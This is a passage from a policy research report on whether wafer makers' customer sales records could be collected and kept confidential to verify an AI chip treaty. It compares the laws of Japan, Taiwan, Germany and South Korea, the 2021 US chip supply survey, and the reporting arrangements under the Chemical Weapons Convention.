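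But a company that receives such a request only "must endeavor to comply". Article 48 lets officials enter the offices of banks and other bodies that help to run the scheme, but not those of wafer makers. Ministers may also ask only for what they need to carry out the act's chapter on stable supply, and checking whether a foreign fab has made undeclared chips is a different purpose. Because a company need only try to comply, it is doubtful that its disclosure would count as "required by law" under its supply contracts.

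SUMCO has a firmer duty, because the government approved and subsidised its plan to make more high-precision wafers. It must report on the plan every year, and ministers can require reports on the plan's progress and "other necessary matters". The plan also had to explain how SUMCO obtains and supplies these wafers. Ministers could probably learn a good deal about its customers this way, as long as their questions related to the plan.

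An amendment passed in June 2026 will widen the government's reach somewhat by letting ministers ask a broad range of companies for documents, information and explanations, according to Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) in *経済安全保障推進法等の改正概要* ("outline of the amendments to the Economic Security Promotion Act"). Ministers will still only be able to make requests, and still only when supplies of a critical good may be at risk. Suppliers and their customers will also have a duty to try to cooperate with each other and the state. These provisions take effect within six months of 17 June 2026.

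Japan's parliament has been wary of going further. When it passed the original act, the lower house urged the government to seek reports under Article 48(1) only as far as reasonably necessary for security, according to the American Chamber of Commerce in Japan's *DRAFT Economic Security Law translation Lower House Supplementary Resolution* (2022). During the 2026 debate, economic security minister Kimi Onoda said that business should in principle be free and restrictions kept to the minimum necessary, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's *経済安全保障推進法等改正法案の審議について* ("on the debate over the amendment bill") (2026). But the upper house called for more precise supply-chain surveys, and the lower house added a clause requiring the government to examine promptly what further measures it needs. That review could lead to a reporting law for wafers, though neither house mentioned one.

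Article 48 does not address sending reports abroad. Article 3 lets the prime minister pass useful information to other parts of the Japanese government, and civil servants commit an offence if they leak what they learn at work. A separate law lets ministries share some economic security information with foreign governments, according to the Cabinet Office's outline. It covers information the government has designated as needing special secrecy to protect national security. Routine sales reports from a private company would not easily meet that description.

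### Taiwan

Taiwan is home to both GlobalWafers and TSMC, so its government would handle the records of a supplier and of the world's most important customer for AI wafers. Taiwan's Trade Secrets Act covers information used in production, sales or operations, which clearly includes order volumes. Anyone who takes or leaks a secret for illegal gain, or to harm its owner, faces up to five years in prison. If the person intends the secret for use abroad, including in mainland China, the sentence is one to ten years.

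Taiwan's National Security Act carries heavier penalties but covers fewer secrets. Since 2022, anyone who steals or leaks trade secrets about "national core key technologies" for a foreign state or mainland China has faced five to twelve years in prison and a fine of up to NT$100 million. The government's first list of these technologies, published in December 2023, included chipmaking at 14 nanometres and below, along with the key gases, chemicals and equipment for it.

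A report that gave only the number of wafers delivered to a fab would probably fall outside the act, because a count is not a technology. Including product codes would be riskier. If a code led to the full specification of a wafer that TSMC had developed with a supplier for one advanced process, a prosecutor might treat that specification as part of the process technology. Inspectors could reduce the risk by accepting broad categories, such as "300 mm epitaxial, prime", instead of codes.

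Taiwan has no general power like Japan's to question companies about supplies of critical goods. Its Statistics Act obliges companies to answer official surveys truthfully, but lets officials use individual answers only for statistics. Export controls provide some information on particular customers. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to the list of organisations to which its exporters need permission to ship. Officials would learn of a planned sale to SMIC from the permit application, but not of a delivery from GlobalWafers to TSMC within Taiwan, which needs no export permit.

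Taiwan's Trade Secrets Act bars officials from disclosing a company's trade secrets "without due cause". A new law could supply that cause by naming the inspectorate as a permitted recipient. It would need unusual care, since Taiwan would have to take part through a side arrangement. If the inspectorate employed Chinese staff, Taiwan's parliament might well refuse to pass the law unless those staff were kept from seeing TSMC's purchases.

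### Germany

Siltronic, the only one of the five large makers based in the European Union, must follow both German and EU law. Germany's trade secrets act, the GeschGehG, would allow it to report customer volumes if either required it. The closest existing powers to demand this information are in the EU Chips Act of 2023.

In normal times, the Chips Act relies largely on public data and voluntary answers to monitor the industry. The European Commission can demand more only after the Council, which represents the member states' governments, has declared a chip crisis. The Commission can then ask companies along the supply chain about their production capacity, current disruptions and other data it needs to deal with the crisis. A company that deliberately gives false answers can be fined up to €300,000.

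The Council had not declared a crisis by the end of 2025, even though a dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia disrupted supplies to European carmakers that autumn. A suspicion that a distant fab was buying too many wafers would therefore be very unlikely to lead to one. The Commission may use what it learns only for the purposes of the act.

One of the crisis rules suggests how European governments might react to a reporting treaty. A company in the EU that receives a request from a non-EU country about its chip business must tell the Commission, so that the Commission can ask for similar information. Lawmakers were probably thinking of the US government's 2021 request to chip companies. They let companies answer such requests but wanted the EU to know whatever a foreign government knew, and they would probably want the same if an inspectorate made the requests.

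The Commission began consulting on a revision of the Chips Act in September 2025. A revised act could extend the duty to provide information beyond crises, but the European Parliament and the Council would both have to agree. A duty to report sales by customer would still need its own article, because inspectors could not learn from more capacity data which wafers each fab bought.

Germany could handle part of the task more simply, by regulation. Its Foreign Trade and Payments Act lets the government impose duties this way to carry out an international agreement that parliament has approved by statute, and lets authorities demand information to check that companies comply. But trade policy belongs mainly to the EU, so Germany might not be free to act alone on exports, and the treaty would probably need an EU regulation as well. German authorities must protect business secrets that companies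 give them unless a law permits disclosure.

### South Korea

South Korea's trade secret law covers both technical and business information. SK siltron's sales to a memory maker would count as a trade secret if both companies kept them confidential. Someone who leaks a trade secret for use abroad, with an improper aim, can go to prison for up to 15 years.

South Korea's Industrial Technology Protection Act creates more uncertainty. It protects a list of "national core technologies", which includes advanced memory manufacturing. Since July 2025, leaking one abroad has carried at least three years in prison and a fine of up to 6.5 billion won. The act also restricts what people may do with lawfully obtained information that contains protected technology.

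A dispute in 2018 shows how broadly officials can read "technology". Former Samsung workers who had fallen ill, and relatives of those who had died, wanted to see reports on chemical exposure in the company's chip plants. Samsung objected. The industry ministry decided that the reports contained national core technology, because an expert could infer details of the process from information such as the layout, the names of chemicals and the *monthly amounts used*. Wafer deliveries reveal much less than a list of process chemicals, since every process step uses the same wafer. Even so, a ministry that counts monthly chemical use as technology might also count monthly wafer deliveries broken down by product and building, so SK siltron would want a ruling before it reported anything.

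South Korea's main supply-chain law has been in force since June 2024. It sets up an early-warning system for goods important to economic security, and a fund that lends to companies that make their supplies more secure. Ministries can ask companies for data on the goods the ministries monitor. Like Japan's law, it is designed to help domestic industry get what it needs, not to show whether a customer is using its wafers honestly. It does not clearly allow ministries to pass company data to an international body.

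A treaty might take effect more directly in South Korea than elsewhere, because its constitution gives properly ratified treaties the same force as domestic law. A statute would still have to specify what companies must report, by when, and what happens if they refuse. It should also state that a report to the inspectorate does not count as a leak or an export of national core technology.

### The four countries compared

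| | Are customer volumes a trade secret? | Can the government compel them now? | May it pass them to an international body? | What would a treaty need? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Japan** | Yes, if kept secret | Partly. Ministers can ask about sales to protect supplies, but most companies need only try to comply | No clear power for routine sales reports | A binding duty to report by customer, for treaty purposes, and permission to pass the reports on |
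| **Taiwan** | Yes, if kept secret | Partly. Surveys and export permits give some data, but there is no general power over sales by customer | No clear power | A reporting law that names the inspectorate, and protection from the National Security Act |
| **Germany** | Yes, if kept secret and the holder has a legitimate interest | Partly. The EU can ask for supply data in a declared crisis, and German officials can check compliance with trade law | Not under the Chips Act, which limits use to its own purposes | A statute approving the treaty, and probably an EU regulation |
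| **South Korea** | Yes, if kept secret and of independent value | Partly. Ministries can ask for data on goods they monitor | No clear power, and some reports might count as core technology | A reporting law, and protection from the Industrial Technology Protection Act |

Laws requiring this disclosure would be fairly ordinary. Governments already make companies give confidential information to tax, customs and competition authorities, and many make chemical companies declare their production under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The difficulty is that the laws would need to take effect together, unless the treaty limited declared fabs to suppliers that report. If Japan and Germany passed reporting laws but Taiwan and South Korea did not, a fab with approved suppliers in all four could move its extra orders to the makers that didn't report.

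### Plants outside the home country

Some of the five makers' plants are outside their home countries. Siltronic makes wafers in Singapore and the United States as well as Germany. GlobalWafers has plants in countries including Japan, South Korea, Italy, Malaysia, China and the United States. SUMCO produces in Taiwan through a joint venture with the Formosa Plastics group, and Shin-Etsu has plants in the United States, Malaysia, Britain and Taiwan.

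A state can normally enforce its laws only on its own territory. If Siltronic's Singapore plant ships wafers straight to a fab in Taiwan, the wafers never pass through German customs, and German officials cannot inspect the delivery notes in Singapore. But they can order the parent company in Munich to hand over records that it holds or has the right to obtain. Since a wafer maker coordinates its large customers centrally and consolidates the group's accounts, the parent probably has most of the records inspectors would want.

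The country where a plant is located may object to disclosure. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. GlobalWafers has a plant at Kunshan, near Shanghai, and if Taiwan ordered the company to hand over that plant's sales records, it might be unable to obey both governments. A joint venture can cause a similar but milder problem, because the local partner may refuse to release data about its own customers or affiliates.

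The simplest answer is for each state to collect reports from the plants on its territory, whoever owns them. Japan's Article 48(1) already works this way, since it applies to companies that make or sell the product in Japan, including a GlobalWafers subsidiary. The treaty would then need members beyond the makers' four home countries. Singapore and the United States would be the most important additions, and Malaysia and Italy would also have to join if their plants supplied relevant wafers.

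States could instead make each parent company report for its whole group, as tax authorities already do with large multinationals. The parent files a tax report on its business in every country, and the authorities share it with other governments under international agreements. For wafers, this approach would cover plants in countries that had not joined the treaty, as long as local law let the parent have the data.

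Using both methods would be safest, but inspectors would have to avoid counting the same wafers twice. Suppose the invented fab that normally buys 44,000 wafers a month gets 4,400 of them from Siltronic's Singapore plant. If Germany and Singapore both reported those wafers and nobody matched the entries, the total would be 48,400, the same figure that suggested undeclared production in the earlier example. The inspectorate could remove the duplicate if each report included a shipment number and the plant of origin.

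Reporting duties should apply to each plant's shipments rather than to sales, because they would then be harder to escape. A maker that wanted to protect a customer could start invoicing it within days through a subsidiary in a country outside the treaty, while the same plant kept making the wafers. Moving production there would be slower, because the customer would usually have to qualify the other plant first.

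## Would wafer makers cooperate, judging by what the chip industry has disclosed before?

If an inspectorate asked wafer makers for their customer records without a law requiring them to comply, most would probably reply without identifying their customers. Chip companies did much the same in 2021, when the US government asked them for supply-chain data during the pandemic chip shortage. That request is the closest real test of voluntary reporting, although most of the companies named in news coverage made chips rather than wafers.

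### What the United States asked for in 2021

Carmakers were stopping production because they didn't have enough chips, and US officials suspected that some buyers were hoarding them. The US Commerce Department had spent months trying to learn how chipmakers divided their supply among customers. Bloomberg (2021) reported that the department's meetings with companies from different industries had not made them more open.

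On 24 September 2021 the department published a questionnaire, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), with answers due by 8 November. It was open to US and foreign companies at every stage of the supply chain, including materials suppliers, so wafer makers could take part. It had 13 questions for companies that make or sell chips and for their suppliers, and another 13 for companies that buy chips.

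The department asked sellers which products had the largest backlog of orders. For each product, it asked for the past month's sales, the top three customers and each one's estimated share of sales. It also asked sellers how many days of stock they held, how their orders had compared with their sales over three years, and whether they had changed their purchases of materials. It asked buyers for their purchases in 2019 and 2021, their average monthly orders and the usual length of their commitments.

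A wafer maker that answered in full would have revealed a lot about its biggest customers. If it had sold 500,000 wafers of one product in the past month, 30 percent of them to TSMC, officials could work out that TSMC had bought about 150,000. They still would not know which fabs received the wafers, or what TSMC bought the month after. The 4,400 extra wafers that the invented fab buys for undeclared chips would be less than 1 percent of that product's sales, and rounding an estimated share could hide them. A new customer with small orders would not be among the top three customers.

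According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Supporting Statement for Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, all submissions were "entirely voluntary", and officials would combine the figures in a database. Companies could mark answers as confidential, and the department would then publish only a version without them.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo made that sound less convincing when she warned that the government had "other tools in our tool box" for companies that didn't answer, according to Reuters (2021). One was the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the US government demand information from industry.

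### What the companies kept back

TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, told reporters in early October that the company "absolutely will not hand over sensitive information, particularly client data", according to SupplyChainBrain's *Top Global Chipmakers Resist Biden Bid for Supply Chain Data* (2021). Three of TSMC's five largest customers were American, so much of the information it was withholding from the US government belonged to US companies. A Taiwanese minister who also sat on TSMC's board told legislators that confidentiality agreements prevented the company from disclosing sensitive details (Taipei Times, 2021).

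TSMC filed anyway, three days before the deadline. It sent one public document and two restricted ones, according to Caixin's *Chipmaker TSMC Assures Customer Confidentiality in Data Submission to Washington* (2021). The public one answered questions about TSMC's mix of chip types in 2019 and 2020, but left out customer names, inventories and its main bottlenecks. The restricted documents may have contained more, but TSMC said its response included no customer-specific information, a statement that presumably covers all three documents.

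Samsung asked the department to keep its whole submission confidential, according to Hankyoreh's *S. Korean chipmakers submitted data to US, but left out sensitive information* (2021). It still left out customer information "because contract terms do not allow us to disclose it", according to a company statement quoted in The Nation Thailand's *Samsung, SK hynix withhold key data in US request* (2021). SK hynix published part of its answer and also omitted client details. The Israeli chipmaker Tower described its customers only by industry, and ASE, a Taiwanese chip packager, left most of the public form blank, according to Lee and Yang's *South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data* (2021).

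Faced with this resistance, the department let companies leave out client names and group their sales by use, such as cars, PCs and phones. Before the deadline, Kim (2021) reported that Samsung and the US side had broadly agreed on "second-tier" data, without client names or stock levels. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2021) submitted industry-wide figures. Wafer makers could offer inspectors a similar compromise by splitting their sales into memory and logic, but nobody could use those figures to check an individual fab.

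Samsung's reply is the most discouraging for a voluntary scheme. US officials had promised not to publish confidential answers, and Samsung marked everything confidential, yet it would not tell even the officials who its customers were. Wafer makers would probably raise the same objection to an inspectorate that offered them only excellent data security.

The US still got useful data. By January 2022 it had more than 150 responses, including some from nearly every major chip producer, and considered them high quality, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information*. Officials calculated, for instance, that buyers' median stock of the chips they struggled most to get had fallen from 40 days' worth in 2019 to less than 5 in 2021. They identified "wafer production capacity" as the main bottleneck, meaning the capacity of fabs,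 not the supply of blank wafers. Raimondo said the survey had produced no evidence of hoarding.

Grouped and partial answers were good enough for a question about the whole market. An inspectorate would want to know about one fab, perhaps one whose owner was hiding something, and it would learn almost nothing about that fab from medians and categories.

Raimondo admitted that in a few cases the department "didn't really get what we needed", and said it would approach those companies one by one. She declined to name them (Shepardson, 2022, *U.S. Commerce Dept says chips shortage to persist, will review some prices*), so they faced no public consequences for holding back too much.

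### The wafer maker that filed

At least one large wafer maker, GlobalWafers, took part. Caixin lists it among the 23 companies that had filed by 8 November but names only five of them, so other wafer makers may have filed too. Caixin does not report what GlobalWafers disclosed. Zhu (2021), in *Companies respond to US chip survey but withhold key data*, an article in the state-run China Daily, put the number of early filers at more than 30 and reported that all of them had withheld information about their customers and production volumes. If that is right, GlobalWafers was willing to answer a government but not to name its customers.

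GlobalWafers also had unusually good reasons to cooperate. It had plants in the United States, and Shepardson noted that the US could compel foreign chip companies with US operations to answer. It was also waiting for regulators to approve its takeover of Siltronic, so it had reason to stay on good terms with governments. The deal failed in January 2022 when Germany did not approve it in time.

GlobalWafers also risked little by annoying its customers with the filing, because demand for wafers was high. In the week before the deadline, the company told investors that its factories were running at full capacity and would stay full through 2022. Most customers wanted new contracts at higher prices to secure wafers for the next three to eight years, and they had already paid more than NT$6 billion in advance, Taipei Times (2021) reported. The same filing would have been riskier in a slump.

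### When an answer became compulsory

A year later the department surveyed the industry again, and this time companies had to reply. Congress had ordered an assessment of US chip supply, and officials ran the survey under the Defense Production Act. Designers, makers and distributors of chips in the United States had 60 days to answer or risk civil and criminal penalties, according to *Got Mail* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2022). The department promised confidentiality and said it would publish only aggregated results. It began publishing them in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Assessment of the Status of the Microelectronics Industrial Base* (2023).

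Samsung's 2021 argument is much weaker under a compulsory survey, because confidentiality clauses usually make an exception for legal duties. Executives also have more reason to comply, because refusing puts them at personal risk.

But the survey covered organisations in the United States. It gave US officials no obvious way to learn what a Japanese wafer plant had shipped to a Taiwanese fab, which is the kind of sale a treaty would need to cover. The survey was also run only once, and organisations had two months to reply. Inspectors who want to notice 4,400 extra wafers a month within a quarter need monthly reports, and companies may resent a permanent reporting duty more than one long form.

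The evidence that companies complied is weaker than the evidence that they refused. The department published a report based on the answers it received, which suggests that enough companies replied to produce one. But they may not have answered every sensitive question fully, and they might not cooperate as much with a foreign inspectorate as with their own government.

### What companies already disclose

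Some information about wafer customers is public, mostly because investors want to know how much a company depends on a few buyers. SunEdison Semiconductor was unusually open, naming its ten largest customers of 2015: GlobalFoundries, Infineon, Intel, Micron, NXP, Samsung, STMicroelectronics, Texas Instruments, TSMC and UMC. Samsung accounted for about 21 percent of the company's sales, TSMC for 14 percent and STMicroelectronics for 11 percent.

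These shares are too coarse to use for checking a fab. A figure of 14 percent could mean anything from 13.5 to 14.5 percent, so rounding alone leaves an uncertainty of about 7 percent in TSMC's purchases. For a fab that buys 44,000 wafers a month, that is around 3,100 wafers. An observer would also have to guess the average wafer price, split the wafers between TSMC's many fabs, and divide a year's sales into months.

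South Korea's stock exchange makes listed companies announce large supply contracts. One such filing covers semiconductor-grade polysilicon that the chemicals company OCI will supply to SK siltron from 2029 to 2034, for 806.5 billion won ($608.8 million), according to pv magazine (2026). At an assumed $30 per kilogram, and 0.3 kilograms for each 300 mm wafer, the contract's value of about $101 million a year would buy enough polysilicon for roughly 11 million wafers a year. An outsider can use the filing to estimate how much silicon SK siltron expects to buy from OCI, but learns nothing about who will buy the wafers.

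The Korean rule also has an exception for secrecy. In July 2025 Samsung announced a chip contract worth about $16.5 billion and withheld the customer's name. The public learned that the customer was Tesla only because Elon Musk said so.

Chinese companies that want to list their shares have to describe how much they depend on their largest customers, and their prospectuses often give yearly sales to each of the top five. A company can ask to replace a customer's name with a code if the name is a commercial secret. Prospectuses may still be the best public source on who buys Chinese wafers, which matters because Chinese wafer makers are the most likely to stay outside a treaty. But a prospectus covers only the years before the listing, and a state preparing to cheat could tell a company not to list.

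| Disclosure | Who is identified | What is measured | What an inspector would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| SunEdison Semiconductor, for 2015 | Ten customers | Share of yearly sales, for three of them | Number of wafers, product, fab and month |
| Siltronic, for 2025 | Three customers | No figure for each customer | All quantities |
| TSMC, for 2024 | Largest suppliers, by code letter | Yearly payments | Supplier's name, number of wafers and fab |
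| OCI's contract with SK siltron | Both companies | Total value over six years | Everything about the wafers |
| Chinese prospectuses | Often five customers, by name or code | Yearly sales to each | Number of wafers, fab, month and recent years |

The disclosure in the table closest to a treaty report is a company's total payments for a year, but inspectors would need the number of wafers of each kind delivered to each fab every month. The existing disclosures would still help them decide which wafer makers to question about which chipmaker.

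### Customers can punish more than regulators can

A wafer maker that weighed only money might rather be fined than anger a customer. Suppose one buyer accounted for 21 percent of Siltronic's sales, as Samsung once did for SunEdison Semiconductor, and moved a tenth of its orders to a rival in protest. Based on its 2025 sales, Siltronic would lose about €28 million in sales a year. The maximum fine for deliberately false answers under the EU Chips Act is €300,000, about a hundredth of that. A treaty law with fines at that level would need another penalty as well, such as criminal liability or the loss of export permits.

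Customers sometimes have influence over their suppliers beyond the orders they place. Samsung, a customer of SunEdison Semiconductor, was also a shareholder until July 2015 and had been its partner in a Korean joint venture. A customer with such ties could use its position inside the supplier to object to disclosure.

A fab's threat to switch wafer makers works only if another maker offers more secrecy. If all five large makers must report in the same way, a fab gains nothing by switching, so the makers can refuse requests for special treatment without losing business. If one maker reports before the others, it alone takes the risk of losing customers.

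ETNews' *Consider the scope of submissions from overseas companies such as TSMC* reported that in 2021 Korean firms struggled until the last minute over how much to include in their submissions, and apparently looked at what TSMC and others had already filed. When everyone copies a cautious early filer, a voluntary scheme collects close to the least that any company has submitted. This is a good argument for fixing the contents of a treaty report by law, even if every maker says it is willing to help.

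### What each government has at stake

A wafer maker's home government could make disclosure much easier by ordering it, or much harder by siding with the customer. The United States is likely to influence that choice in all four countries, because it buys chips from them, controls technology they use and can tax their exports. In 2025 it was already investigating imports of polysilicon and products made from it, under a law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. Polysilicon is made into ingots and then blank wafers (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2025), so a broad tariff could affect the wafer makers. The US could offer exemptions to countries that join a reporting scheme, but a scheme that began as a trade concession might collapse in the next trade dispute.

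**Taiwan.** The government mostly supported its chipmakers in 2021. The economy ministry said chipmakers would not hand over trade secrets without their customers' consent, but the main opposition party still accused it of being too accommodating. One investor asked a court to stop TSMC from giving customer names to foreign governments. Economy minister Wang Mei-hua said her ministry would not intervene in the filings and should not know what companies had submitted, according to Taipei Times (2021). Under a treaty, a Taiwanese national authority would have to read this kind of information, so ministers would need to drop Wang's position.

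Taiwan also has strong reasons not to upset Washington. Taiwan's Control Yuan, a state watchdog, investigated reports that four Taiwanese companies had helped build chip plants in China for Huawei, and warned that the US might retaliate if it thought Taiwan was helping China advance its technology. Taiwan would therefore probably go along with a reporting treaty that the US had joined and wanted enforced, but it would be much less likely to accept one that the US opposed, whatever GlobalWafers preferred.

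**South Korea.** The government and the companies worked closely together in the negotiations. The National Intelligence Service and two ministries backed Samsung in its talks with US officials, Kim reported, and the finance ministry said it had coordinated the level and content of the submissions with the US, according to eeNews Analog. Officials who worked to limit what Samsung disclosed might be reluctant to collect SK siltron's sales records, since Samsung and SK hynix are the obvious customers they would want to protect.

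Memory makers have a particular reason for secrecy because they sell the same design to many buyers. A buyer who knew their inventories and prices could play one maker against another, as one source told Lee and Yang. Wafer purchases are a decent clue to memory output, so records of them would be almost as sensitive as inventory figures.

South Korean companies also have to please both the US and China. An analyst told Lee and Yang that giving the US information about Chinese customers carried geopolitical risks. Samsung and SK hynix both run large memory fabs in China, and since the start of 2026 they have relied on yearly US approval to ship chipmaking equipment to them. China could make trouble for those fabs if Seoul reported too much, and the US could if Seoul reported too little.

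**Japan.** Japan's wafer makers sell mostly to chipmakers abroad, so Tokyo would face less pressure from domestic customers than Seoul or Taipei. Chinese retaliation is the larger worry. In January 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan, China banned exports of goods with military uses to Japanese military users and opened an anti-dumping investigation into Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that supplies silicon for thin films on wafers. Neither measure targeted wafers, but the investigation concerned a product closely related to the wafer makers' business.

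China may be less able to threaten Japanese wafer makers with lost sales than it once was. SUMCO's chairman has said that Chinese memory makers already use domestic wafers in most cases. But China could retaliate against a company's other businesses. Shin-Etsu, for example, also makes rare-earth magnets, and China dominates the supply of rare earths. If reporting on Chinese fabs put that supply at risk, Shin-Etsu would have good reason to lobby against a reporting law even if it sold no wafers to China.

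**Germany.** Siltronic's three largest customers are all foreign, so the German government has no national champion among them to protect. The German chipmaker Infineon was among the companies that told the US in 2021 they would be "very forthcoming" with data, according to Reuters' *U.S. says firms may meet chip data request* (2021). SK hynix was too, but it later withheld its customers' names, so such promises deserve some caution. The strongest opposition might come from German carmakers, which sell many cars in China and recently learned from the Nexperia dispute how quickly a conflict over chips can affect their factories.

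A real reporting scheme could provoke a stronger reaction in China than the US request for chip data did in 2021. Global Times' *Chip data request latest instance of US hegemony, may hit legal snags* (2021) quoted observers who attacked the request as bullying, and suggested that companies could sue over any damage. Other people in China criticized TSMC for complying. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese critics express dismay over Taiwan chip maker TSMC’s compliance* cited an analyst who saw little threat, since TSMC had followed standard practice and respected its customers' rights. Wafer makers could not offer China that reassurance if they reported monthly deliveries to each Chinese fab.

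Wafer makers' cooperation therefore depends heavily on whether China joins. If it did, its fabs could sign waivers, and a Japanese maker that reported a sale to SMIC would be carrying out a duty China had accepted. If China stayed out, the same report would look like spying on a customer for a rival power. The makers would then probably press their governments to exempt Chinese sales, which are the sales the other members would most want to see.

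## How do existing treaties obtain suppliers' records and keep them confidential?

Arms control treaties usually get suppliers' records through governments. Each state passes a law requiring its companies to report, and a government office sends the figures to the inspectors, often only as national totals. Such records once helped expose a secret weapons programme whose purchases far exceeded any lawful need. They are much less useful for detecting a small diversion from a large, ordinary trade like that in wafers.

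Four arrangements come close enough to wafer reporting to be worth comparing.

| Arrangement | What it covers | Who reports to whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Imports and exports of listed chemicals | Companies to a national authority, which sends totals to the inspectors | Yearly |
| Additional Protocol for nuclear goods | Each export of listed equipment and materials | Companies to their government, which reports to the IAEA | Quarterly |
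| UN inspections in Iraq | Past sales to Iraq | Suppliers and their governments to UN inspectors | On request |
| Iran procurement channel | Planned sales of nuclear-related goods | The seller's government to the UN Security Council | Before each sale |

### Chemicals: company reports become national totals

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 member states, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that they comply. The convention sorts the chemicals it monitors into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 3 is the closest parallel to wafers, because its chemicals have significant legitimate uses and companies make them in large commercial quantities, as UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, notes. Chip factories use one of them, phosphorus oxychloride, to add phosphorus to silicon.

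Companies report their trade to a national authority. Once a year, the authority adds up the reports and tells the OPCW how much of each chemical the country imported and exported, broken down by partner country. For Schedule 3 chemicals, it has to declare totals above 30 tonnes. The OPCW then compares the exporting country's figure with the importing country's.

These totals don't identify companies. Plants that make more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical must also declare themselves, but they give their output only as a broad range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes. Plants that only buy the chemical don't have to declare anything. Inspectors under a wafer treaty that copied this system could learn how many wafers South Korea imported from Japan, but not which fab received them. If a country had ten fabs that each bought 44,000 wafers a month, an extra 4,400 at one of them would raise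 the national total by only 1 percent. National authorities for wafers would therefore have to pass on individual companies' records, which the OPCW mostly doesn't receive.

Germany, Japan and South Korea already have laws that require companies to report their dealings in certain chemicals. Germany's regulation of 1996 requires them to declare imports or exports of a Schedule 3 chemical above one tonne, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. Japan's chemical weapons act of 1995 requires companies to notify the industry ministry, METI, when they handle listed chemicals above set quantities, and lets OPCW inspectors into their plants alongside Japanese officials. South Korea's act dates from 1996 and puts its industry ministry in charge. Companies can be punished for ignoring these laws, but not for ignoring the requests that Japanese ministers can make about supplies of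 critical goods. All three governments could model a wafer law on these laws, which they have administered for decades. Scher and colleagues cite the equivalent US law of 1998 as a precedent for binding private companies under an AI treaty, and it would be a useful model for the wafer makers' American plants.

Germany's threshold is far below the treaty's 30 tonnes so that the national authority can count small exports that together exceed the treaty's limit. If 20 companies each export 2 tonnes of a chemical to the same country, the state must declare the 40-tonne total. But if the law required reports only from companies that export at least 30 tonnes, none of the 20 would have to report, and the authority would miss the exports. A fab could exploit the same gap by splitting its orders among small resellers, so a wafer law should cover every sale of 300 mm prime wafers, however small.

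### When the exporter and the importer disagree

The two sides of a chemical sale often report it differently. Member states declared 807 transfers above the reporting threshold for 2023, and 567 of them (70 percent), involving 89 countries, showed a discrepancy, according to OPCW (2025). The Stimson Center gives rates of 66, 69 and 71 percent for 2017 to 2019, so the problem has not improved much.

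Small differences don't explain this. When both countries declare a sale, the OPCW counts a discrepancy only if their figures differ by more than the declaration threshold, according to the Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022). The threshold for a Schedule 3 chemical is 30 tonnes.

Most known causes of transfer discrepancies are mundane. OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists typing mistakes, litres entered as kilograms, and confusion over punctuation, since "1,500 tonnes" means one and a half tonnes in some countries. An exporter may name a country that the chemical only passed through, or a government may not know what has entered its free port. A shipment that leaves in December and arrives in January creates a discrepancy in both years. Sometimes a state checks its figures and can't explain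 the difference.

The Stimson Center found that national authorities often learn of a mismatch only when the OPCW tells them, and that some have little power to make companies help. There seems to be no public case of such a mismatch leading inspectors to a secret weapons programme. A real diversion could easily go unnoticed among more than 500 mismatches a year.

Wafer reports should be more accurate than chemical ones, because inspectors would deal mainly with a few large makers and a limited number of fabs, and everyone counts wafers in whole pieces. Resellers, free ports and shipping dates would still cause some mismatches. In the earlier example of 50 fabs with four suppliers each, the inspectorate would compare 200 pairs of figures a month. If 10 percent disagreed, it would have 20 mismatches to resolve, which seems manageable. At the 70 percent rate for chemicals, it would have 140.

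Software could catch some errors before the reports go out. The Stimson Center has built a prototype called MATCH, in which chemical companies enter their trades in a shared digital ledger. The system converts units, adds up each country's totals and flags mismatches. It has run only with fictional countries, though on real trade data. Scher and Thiergart suggest a more detailed record for AI hardware, in which companies document each time components are transferred or stored along the chip supply chain. Inspectors could use that record to trace a missing shipment, rather than having only a yearly total to work from.

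On-site inspections also find incomplete declarations. The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024 and recommended adding information to the declarations in 108 cases. But it visited only 10 Schedule 3 sites, about 3 percent of those open to inspection. Inspectors would need to visit the largest fabs much more often to check wafer stocks.

The yearly timetable would be far too slow for chips. In 2024, only 76 of the 102 states that declared their past activities did so on time. The UK government submitted its declaration for 2024 on time, on 18 March 2025, but that was still more than 14 months after the first sales it covered. If the invented fab began buying 4,400 extra wafers a month in January, it would have 66,000 by the end of March the next year, when the report was due. On the earlier assumptions, those wafers would yield about 2.1 million working dies.

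### What happens to confidential chemical data

The Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex lets a state mark the information it submits as confidential. OPCW staff may see only what they need for their work, and must sign secrecy agreements that continue for five years after they leave. If a staff member leaks information, the director-general can discipline them and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. A special commission handles disputes between a state and the organisation. The OPCW isn't liable for leaks by its staff, so a company that lost business because of a leak could not expect compensation from it.

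The annex also gives every member state routine access to the others' yearly declarations. This lets governments check one another, and it does limited commercial harm when the declarations contain national totals or broad ranges. The same access to wafer records could show Chinese officials what TSMC was buying and American officials what SMIC was buying. A wafer treaty would need a stricter access rule or much less detailed reports.

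The OPCW's annual report still refers to one of the eight countries that declared chemical weapons only as "a State Party", because the country asked for its name to be highly protected. Even so, it is widely understood to be South Korea. Code names would probably not hide the identity of fabs either, since anyone in the industry could guess which fab buys 100,000 leading-edge wafers a month.

Confidential records can also leak through accidents or spying. The OPCW reported that member states made 10 errors in handling confidential information in 2024, down from 25 the year before, after it trained their officials. It has also faced an intrusion at its headquarters in December 2021 and sophisticated cyberattacks on its staff, and it says meeting UN security standards will cost another €6 million. An inspectorate with monthly records of every leading-edge fab would be at least as tempting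 a target, and a wafer maker could reasonably ask to review its security before sending any records.

### Nuclear exports, one shipment at a time

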